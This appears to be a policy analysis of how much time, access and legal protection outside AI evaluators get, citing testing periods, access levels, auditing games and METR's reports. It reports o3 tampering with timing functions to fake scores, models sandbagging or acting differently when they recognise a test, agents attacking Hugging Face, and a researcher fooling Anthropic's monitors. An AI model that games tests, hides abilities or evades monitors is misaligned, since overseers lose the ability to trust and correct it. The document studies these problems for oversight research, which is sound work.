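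Both countries give officials some legal ways to disclose information. American federal employees can take evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public safety to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, even if a statute forbids them to publish it. British whistleblowing law protects some disclosures that breach a commercial confidence, but not if making the disclosure is a crime. An evaluator with a frightening result could therefore have less legal protection the more closely that result relates to national security.

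### No power to demand a model

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. The institute is not a regulator, and the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

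*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. According to its early estimates, its lightest round of tests takes one to two weeks, so a gap of that length could make it miss a whole round of tests before a release.

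British ministers had no legal power to use, so they responded with diplomacy. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) described weeks of work with developers and the US government to retain access, including talks at a gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations. He confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

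A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of understanding how AI security incidents happen and stopping them recurring. Ministers plan to consult industry and then make secondary legislation, so the amendment does not yet give the institute a right to see a model before release. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, so the government's main programme offered no other obvious route to one.

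In the United States, section 3 of the executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The institute's role has no statutory basis. Transformer reported in July that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies had a legal duty to listen to the institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill then before Congress, would write the institute's existing functions into law and increase its funding. This would make the institute harder to abolish but would not require developers to hand over models.

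The American government has other ways to pressure developers. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The institute seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

### What the institutes publish and what they pass on

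OpenAI's September 2025 account shows how much a developer can share confidentially with a government tester. The British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it non-public prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that testers could examine the others separately, and met with the testers about weekly.

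The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The public account describes the resulting repairs only by type, such as product fixes and further training for the systems that detect misuse, and includes the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Readers can infer that testers were still finding such attacks, but not how many they found or whether OpenAI fixed every reported flaw before release.

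According to the same account, the American institute had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its attack testing on the released product, where it found two new security flaws. It first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, and the public learned the details afterward.

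In both cases the developer gave the fullest public account. Transformer found the same pattern in 2026. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American one.

The American institute has also published under its own name. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cites the institute's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. The evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the testers needed no agreement with the company and had made it no promise that could delay the report.

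In June 2026 the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd's letter called for publication to resume, which his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presented as a way to keep America's competitive edge. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked why the institute had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). Protecting developers' trade secrets is a poor explanation for withholding information about models that anyone can download. A decision within the government is more likely, and neither a better agreement with developers nor a change to section 1905 would reverse it.

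The institute's independence from the White House has also weakened. It has no permanent leader, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute its findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more attention and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior officials would answer directly to two White House officials.

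The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres that already work in secure facilities and take no money from developers. This would add a second opinion without publishing anything secret.

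### Does legal secrecy explain the access?

Developers have given these institutes deep access. Laws that punish officials for leaking probably make companies' lawyers more comfortable with this, but the evidence does not show how much of the access is due to these laws rather than to expertise, classified knowledge or political pressure. Some of the evidence counts against secrecy law as the main cause.

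In OpenAI's 2025 account, the British institute had at least as much access as the American one, even though American officials face a general criminal offence for leaking commercial secrets and British officials do not. This suggests that criminal penalties are not the main factor in access, but the comparison is rough. The two teams were testing different things, and the British institute is much larger, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff by Transformer's count. METR, a private body without any special secrecy statute, has also seen companies' most capable internal models and their raw reasoning under contract.

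OpenAI credits the institutes with expertise in machine learning, national security and metrology, the science of measurement. It may not have listed all its motives when publicly thanking two governments, but its explanation is plausible. The vulnerability reports were useful to OpenAI, and many of them required skills that a secrecy law does not provide.

Classified knowledge is harder to separate from secrecy. The AI Security Institute argues that state testers can draw on national security information, and that working out how an AI model might contribute to an attack often requires sensitive details about attack methods and potential attackers. Governments share such details only with people who are legally bound to protect them. A developer that wants its model tested using this information therefore also gets testers bound by secrecy law, and its decision to cooperate doesn't show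 whether it valued the information or the secrecy.

The 17-day interruption is the best evidence of political pressure. British secrecy law stayed the same throughout, while access depended on a White House request and then on negotiations to reverse it. American developers also had reason to stay on good terms with an administration that had just restricted one company's models and delayed another's. That may partly explain their cooperation with the American institute, although several of the agreements are older than those decisions.

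## How much time and access testers report, and what experiments show it changes

Developers and evaluators publish the length of a test more often than the contract that governs it. The figure is usually given in one sentence of a system card or an evaluator's report. Some figures cover the days the evaluator had access to the model, some cover the days the evaluator spent working, and some cover the time between first access and release.

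### Disclosed testing periods

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these sentences for models released up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the compilation is useful mainly for finding the original documents. An asterisk in the table marks a figure taken from miclchen's quotation of the named document. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which cites Anthropic's system cards.

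| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began in August 2022; no length of access given | OpenAI's system card* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Google's technical report* |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers | Early March to late June, so about ten weeks before release | OpenAI's system card* |
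| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | Six days | METR's report* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | METR's report* |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Seven days | OpenAI's system card*; METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI's system card; METR's report* |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues |
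| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo, British institute | Less than a week | Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report* |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | British institute; American institute | Eight days; one week | Anthropic's system card* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | British institute; American institute | Three working days; one week | Anthropic's system card* |
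| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | OpenAI's system card* |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Almost none of the periods in the table are that long. The GPT-4o period is, but it covers a whole testing campaign rather than any one tester's access. METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly four weeks before its release and worked on the model for three. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The period of more than five weeks that xAI reported to the Future of Life Institute would be an exception, but xAI didn't name the evaluators, so outsiders can't check it.

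METR complained in its report on o3 and o4-mini that it had done the work "over only three weeks". OpenAI's system card for the two models gives 15 days, which would be the same period if OpenAI counted working days. METR also objected to the kind of testing on offer. According to OpenAI's summary of the objection, tests of what a fully trained model can do let outsiders give only limited assurances about safety, and firmer assurances might require testing during development and checks for sandbagging, in which a model hides its full abilities.

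METR got no more time to test GPT-5, but it got better access. It could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note. Three months later, METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The longer engagements came in 2026 and were mostly not tied to a release. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, according to Charnock and colleagues, and OpenAI's embedded pilots are due to last six weeks to four months. According to the disclosed figures, evaluators have gained time inside companies, but the time they get before a release has stayed at roughly one to three weeks, and sometimes less.

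### What a short window costs

To get meaningful results, an evaluator first has to connect its testing software to the developer's interface, adapt its tasks and find out which prompts and tools produce the model's best performance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, build software suited to the particular model or rerun failed tests, so they find mainly the obvious vulnerabilities.

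Apollo got a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it declined to give any formal assessment. An evaluator less sure of its position might have run its old tests and reported the scores.

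Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. After six days with o1-preview, METR could say that the model did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. Tests with no deadline can have the same problem. METR spent about one working day per model on elicitation when it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and warned that different supporting software might draw out much more. Anyone could use those models for as long as they liked, so METR was short of staff rather than access time. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists evaluations of models from Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek besides its work on GPT-5. Longer access from one developer would not by itself have given METR more staff to do the testing.

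Technical problems also disrupt test runs. METR had trouble giving one of Alibaba's models a larger budget for each attempt because it was using an unreliable service. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned of a possible bug so late that METR had little time to start again.

Repeated attempts matter because a model can behave differently each time. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to make code run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 40%), it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timing functions so that the code seemed implausibly fast. At that rate, METR would have had an even chance of seeing no tampering if it had run the task only three times. Across all tasks, o3 cheated in roughly 1% of attempts. A tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing behavior that rare at least once.

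Testers then have to check the results, because a suspiciously good score may mean that the model cheated, and a bad one may mean that the test broke. They can't identify some explanations however long they look. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but according to OpenAI's system card, sandbagging would not necessarily have been detectable there.

The last drawback is that the model keeps changing. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. A former technical employee of OpenAI called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. A longer window can make the problem worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal during the 20 business days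 before release, so an evaluator who starts early may end up describing a version that has since been replaced. More time therefore helps most if the evaluator can start on an early checkpoint and keep several days for the final one. A rule that sets only a total number of days would let the developer decide how to divide them between checkpoints.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply a tester can access the model, how much information they get about it and how long they have. To see how the levels differ, suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and the model does badly on every task.

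At AL1 the tester has black-box access. It can send prompts to several checkpoints, read the model's raw reasoning and switch off the filters around it. It can also use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. The developer supplies basic facts such as the model's standing instructions, the dangerous topics in its training data and a list of safeguards. The tester can then rule out the filters and the usual refusals as causes of the bad scores. Even one success would have shown that the model had the ability, but the bad scores don't prove that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt might have worked or the model might have held back.

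AL2 adds grey-box access. The tester can train the model further on its own data, change how the model picks its words, and see the probability it assigned to each one. If a little training on worked examples makes the scores rise sharply, the model probably had the ability already. The tester has better grounds for believing the model lacks the ability if the scores stay low. The probabilities also save time. A tester who only reads outputs needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries. If the answer is short and fixed, a tester with the probabilities can calculate that rate in a single pass. The tester still cannot see whether the model recognised the tasks as a test.

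At AL3 the tester has white-box access to the model's activations (the internal values it computes), a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the developer's full internal test reports. The tester could check the activations for signs that the model was treating the tasks as a test or hiding what it knew. AL3 would provide the best evidence of the three levels, but it would not prove the model harmless, because methods for reading activations miss some of these signs and raise false alarms.

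The levels are a first attempt, and the definition of AL1 seems inconsistent. AL1 includes at least 20 business days, yet the accompanying text describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to rerun tests or design their own. If the 20 days are a requirement, most of the tests in the table above fall short of the lowest level. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than the researchers knew.

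According to developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute in 2025, the deepest access outsiders had to the models themselves was AL1. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had given outsiders a helpful-only or base model, and Google DeepMind had switched off its safety filters for them. Google DeepMind and xAI let testers send more requests than customers can, but still set a limit, while Z.ai reported no limits. In January 2026 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private. Goodfire's later pilot at OpenAI would be an exception if Goodfire counts as an outside evaluator.

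Developers could easily grant some of the missing access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible, because developers can provide it through an interface without handing over the model. The main objection is that outsiders can use the word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, which an NDA forbids but cannot physically prevent. Extra time and deeper access also cannot substitute for each other. Some weaknesses, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), are very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset, while a tester with only three days could make little use of AL3.

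Brundage and colleagues rate how much confidence an audit deserves on a scale of four assurance levels, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the top two not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. A contract or law could not deliver those top two levels until someone solves these problems.

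### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues for going beyond black-box testing. Apollo wrote it with AVERI, where Brundage works. The paper's main argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all written in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

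Apollo and OpenAI measured how o3's reasoning about being tested affects how often it acts covertly. Removing the passages in which the model reasoned that it was being tested raised the rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send prompts would have seen the 13.2% rate without learning that it nearly doubles when those passages are removed.

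Reading a model's reasoning does not always reveal whether it has recognised a test, because it can do so without writing that down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Using another technique for turning activations into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Both analyses required access to the model's internals.

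Apollo asks that outside evaluators get, at minimum, access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and activations. It also asks for access parity, which means that outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any access the developer's own staff used to test a model, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. For example, Anthropic has suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in some of its models during its own tests, and Apollo would like outside testers to be able to do the same.

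Apollo has an interest in this because its work depends on access, and its evidence is stronger for some requests than for others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which black-box access does not allow, but it did not require reading activations. The case for access to activations rests mostly on Anthropic's findings about its own models. The request for parity is the easiest to defend because the developer has already set up this access for its staff. A developer that needed the access to trust its own results can also hardly argue that outsiders do not need it.

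### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which was conducted after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026, describes the investigators' working conditions in unusual detail. According to the report, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mainly about what the AI agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions.

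METR's investigation was planned for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion itself. This was a reasonable start, but it could miss agents involved in less obvious ways. After METR's first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited the team back for 5 and 6 August. METR's second draft listed gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited the team back again for 15 and 16 August with many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

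The extra days changed the findings. METR traced a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages back to their senders and estimated that it now had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. METR also corrected mistakes. For example, the investigators had thought a recurring term in the transcripts was the name of a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

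The investigators also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This made sense for security, but it meant that METR could read what the model had done but could not test what it would do under other conditions. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. It spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

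*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a method for such investigations, names these kinds of access. It uses "grey-box" for logs and records from a deployed system, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use the term for partial access to the model's internals. Under the definitions in *AI Forensics*, METR had much of what a grey-box investigator gets but could not send the model a prompt, which even a black-box tester can do. Because each level of access does not always include the one below it, an agreement that promises a "level" may also need to list what that level contains.

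OpenAI also set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Either way, the period left out related behaviour during training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. METR did not examine some of the most important questions for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

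More access could not make up for METR's shortage of human attention. OpenAI raised METR's limit on AI use tenfold, to 400 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) a minute, and METR spent about $400,000 worth of free credits. Much of this went to having AI agents read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that METR sometimes took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

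METR believes that OpenAI's willingness to share more data greatly strengthened the report, which still had serious gaps after the planned two days.

### Experiments with planted behaviour

Testers' reports cannot show what an evaluator missed, because nobody knows everything there was to find. In exercises called auditing games, researchers have therefore planted a behaviour in a model and asked teams to find it without telling them what it was.

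In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies.

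This is consistent with the case for deeper access, but one team's failure is weak evidence, since the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams also had access to the training data, which real evaluators seldom get, and some of them found clues by searching it. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, no leading company appears to have told outside evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires, which is little more than a list of topics.

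In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a harder game. They gave five models to a detection team of three or four people. Two performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. One underperformed on many kinds of task by imitating a weaker model, and the other only on hacking challenges. The remaining three models were harmless, but the opposing team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, to cause false alarms.

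The detection team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one model correctly, wrongly flagged all three harmless models, and was confident that only the broad sandbagger was fit for release.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training the broad sandbagger on a single correct example raised its scores so sharply that the team caught it. The team also cleared one harmless model, but it wrongly cleared the narrow sandbagger, which it had previously suspected. It finished with two correct answers out of five, still worse than chance.

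Lack of time seems to explain some of the detection team's other mistakes. The team did not manage to train any model on the hacking challenges, and it never trained one of the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues did this training afterwards, and the results suggested that the team would likely have caught the narrow sandbagger and cleared that harmless model. But they already knew which models were sandbagging, which makes success look easier than it would have been. Training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a few false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

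The game does not cleanly separate the effects of access and time, because the second phase added both and used the same five models. The first phase was also not a pure test of black-box access, because the team already had the probes. These would have led to somewhat better answers, but the team had no good way to check their results and did not trust them enough to rely on them, so the deeper access helped little.

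Taylor and colleagues also used a small sample of ten models, including five from an easier practice game, and only one detection team. They built both sandbaggers in the main game from the same underlying model. They also planted the behaviour, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to catch. They say their results cannot support numerical detection rates.

### Successors in 2026

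Later work has tried to make such comparisons more systematic. *AuditBench* provides a common set of models on which researchers can compare auditing tools. The models have different hidden behaviours and are trained to varying degrees not to confess them when asked. This partly addresses the problem of drawing conclusions from one or two planted behaviours.

Another experiment, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), recorded how people's judgments changed as they got more time. Auditors looked for deliberate sabotage in records of research projects, knowing that each record had an even chance of containing some. They had the code, the results, two audits written by an AI model, and unlimited computing power, but only 90 minutes of their own working time. They wrote down their suspicions and their confidence after 30, 60 and 90 minutes.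 They struggled to catch the sabotage. Like METR at OpenAI, they were short of human hours but not computing power, though we can infer little from such a short experiment about the difference between one week and four.

Audit reports can cite more evidence and still be less useful. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared reports based on a model's visible behaviour with white-box reports, which are based on its internals, using 60 cases and five reviewers. The white-box reports cited about ten items of evidence each, against four for the others. But reviewers rated the white-box reports less useful, at an average of 4.00 against 4.68, and a control version with shuffled white-box evidence produced nearly as many citations as the real evidence did. A reader could easily mistake a long list of internal measurements for a thorough audit. Reports that combined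 both kinds of evidence did about as well on correctness as those based on behaviour alone.

Background information also has mixed effects. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varied the information given to automated auditors and found that it can change the results, but earlier transcripts from the model under test made no convincing difference. The experiment used only AI judges, so it does not show how human evaluators would use the same material.

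### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Testers' reports and experiments agree most clearly that limited time and access make reassuring results less reliable. METR could not put a ceiling on o1-preview's abilities, and the British detection team endorsed the model that was deceiving it. Even a short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the tester's time and access. A result published without those conditions is therefore hard to interpret, which is a strong argument for giving testers the right to disclose the limits they worked under.

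They also agree that the kind of access can matter more than the number of days. Training on one correct example exposed a sandbagging model that 160 person-hours of other methods had missed. If this holds for real models, an evaluator negotiating with a developer might do better to ask for fine-tuning than for another week of prompting. Fine-tuning is an AL2 measure that developers could provide now. The evidence for white-box access is more mixed. Anthropic's findings on unspoken awareness show that outputs can hide something important, but the probes in the British game raised false alarms, and the white-box audit reports were no more useful to their reviewers.

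The disclosed testing periods are a selected sample, because developers and evaluators choose what to publish. miclchen warns that many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. The missing periods could be shorter, because developers have little reason to advertise a rushed test, or longer, because the government institutes publish little about their most sensitive work. The tests also differ in purpose, so an average of the periods would mean very little. Eight days may be enough for SecureBio to run biology tests it has already built but far too few for Apollo to invent new tests.

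No experiment has varied an evaluator's legal status. In the auditing games, the researchers gave each team its access, and nobody could withdraw it, delay a checkpoint or refuse to invite the team back. The games can show what testers can find with a given amount of time and access, but not whether a statute would get them more time or access than a contract does, or whether testers with a legal right to return would report more frankly.

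## What happened when testers came to publish

An evaluator that has had enough time and access still needs the developer to clear its report before publication. Contracts set out what a developer may cut, and published reports give some idea of what developers have cut. The best-documented cases all involve METR, which usually tells readers when a developer has reviewed its work.

### OpenAI's reviews of two METR reports in 2025

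OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the deletions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the deletions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable.

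OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to cut the reasoning extracts, because competitors can use a model's written reasoning to train their own. The missing context about the interim report is a greater loss to readers. METR delivered that report six days before its final one came out, so the context might have helped readers judge whether an outside finding could still have changed OpenAI's plans. Readers could tell from the GPT-5 report that OpenAI had reviewed it, but they learned which kinds of material were missing only from a forum comment.

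The other review concerned gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to let anyone download. People who have a model's weights can retrain it for harmful purposes, and the developer cannot take it back. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach the "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, as defined in the company's policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework. METR reviewed the method and results under an NDA that required it to submit its write-up to OpenAI for review and approval.

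OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It received an early draft of OpenAI's paper on the experiments, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model. It then made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

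OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. By METR's count, it fully carried out five of the six urgent ones. The sixth was a request for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI changed a threshold after seeing a score.

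The only material deletion OpenAI requested from the gpt-oss review concerned this same point. In describing how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR did so, explained the deletion in a footnote, and said that its conclusions had not changed.

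One reason to keep drafts confidential is that they contain mistakes, and researchers who expect to see those mistakes in print may stop showing drafts to reviewers. But OpenAI had sent this draft to outsiders for advice, and comparing it with the final paper is one of the most direct ways to see what effect the advice had. Readers know from the footnote that a comparison existed and what it was about, but not whether OpenAI's draft was more or less specific about the thresholds than its published paper.

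METR's statement that the review did not change its conclusions is credible, but it covers only differences between the text before the review and the text afterwards. An evaluator that knows the developer will read every line may write more cautiously from the start, and comparing drafts would not reveal that. OpenAI also had to approve the text that contained the statement.

OpenAI kept these terms for later models. In its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR wrote that it had worked under a "standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the reports. A review that includes communications staff can protect a company's reputation as well as its trade secrets. OpenAI still approved the GPT-5.6 Sol report, in which METR said it had no robust estimate of the model's abilities.

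### Four private reports and a public one

METR obtained better terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, on the risk that AI agents working inside an AI company might deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received private reports and controlled the release of their non-public evidence, but METR says none of them had editorial control.

Despite their power over the evidence, the companies let some unflattering findings be published. METR's progress report for June said that the researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model, had disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort" (METR, 2026). But METR added that the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, whereas a real model would have to do much of its planning in writing. Monitors that covered this material would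 have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

The lack of similar findings about Google, Meta or OpenAI is not evidence that their monitors are stronger, because METR describes the work inside Anthropic as the most unusual part of the project. When several developers contribute to one report, the one that gives evaluators the most access can look worse than the others.

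This arrangement also kept non-public evidence out of the public report unless the company agreed to its release, whereas under the usual redaction right a fact stays in unless the developer objects. A company could therefore, in principle, withhold something by not answering. Because the private reports remain unpublished, outsiders cannot compare them with the public one to see how much the companies held back.

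The better terms did not carry over to OpenAI's next release. In May, OpenAI had accepted that METR would have the final say over the text, but the following month it required approval of METR's whole report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For that test, it also gave METR updated answers to questions from the Frontier Risk Report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

The heaviest redactions so far are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones (recursive self-improvement), progress might become too fast for people to supervise.

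Anthropic invited METR in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

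METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

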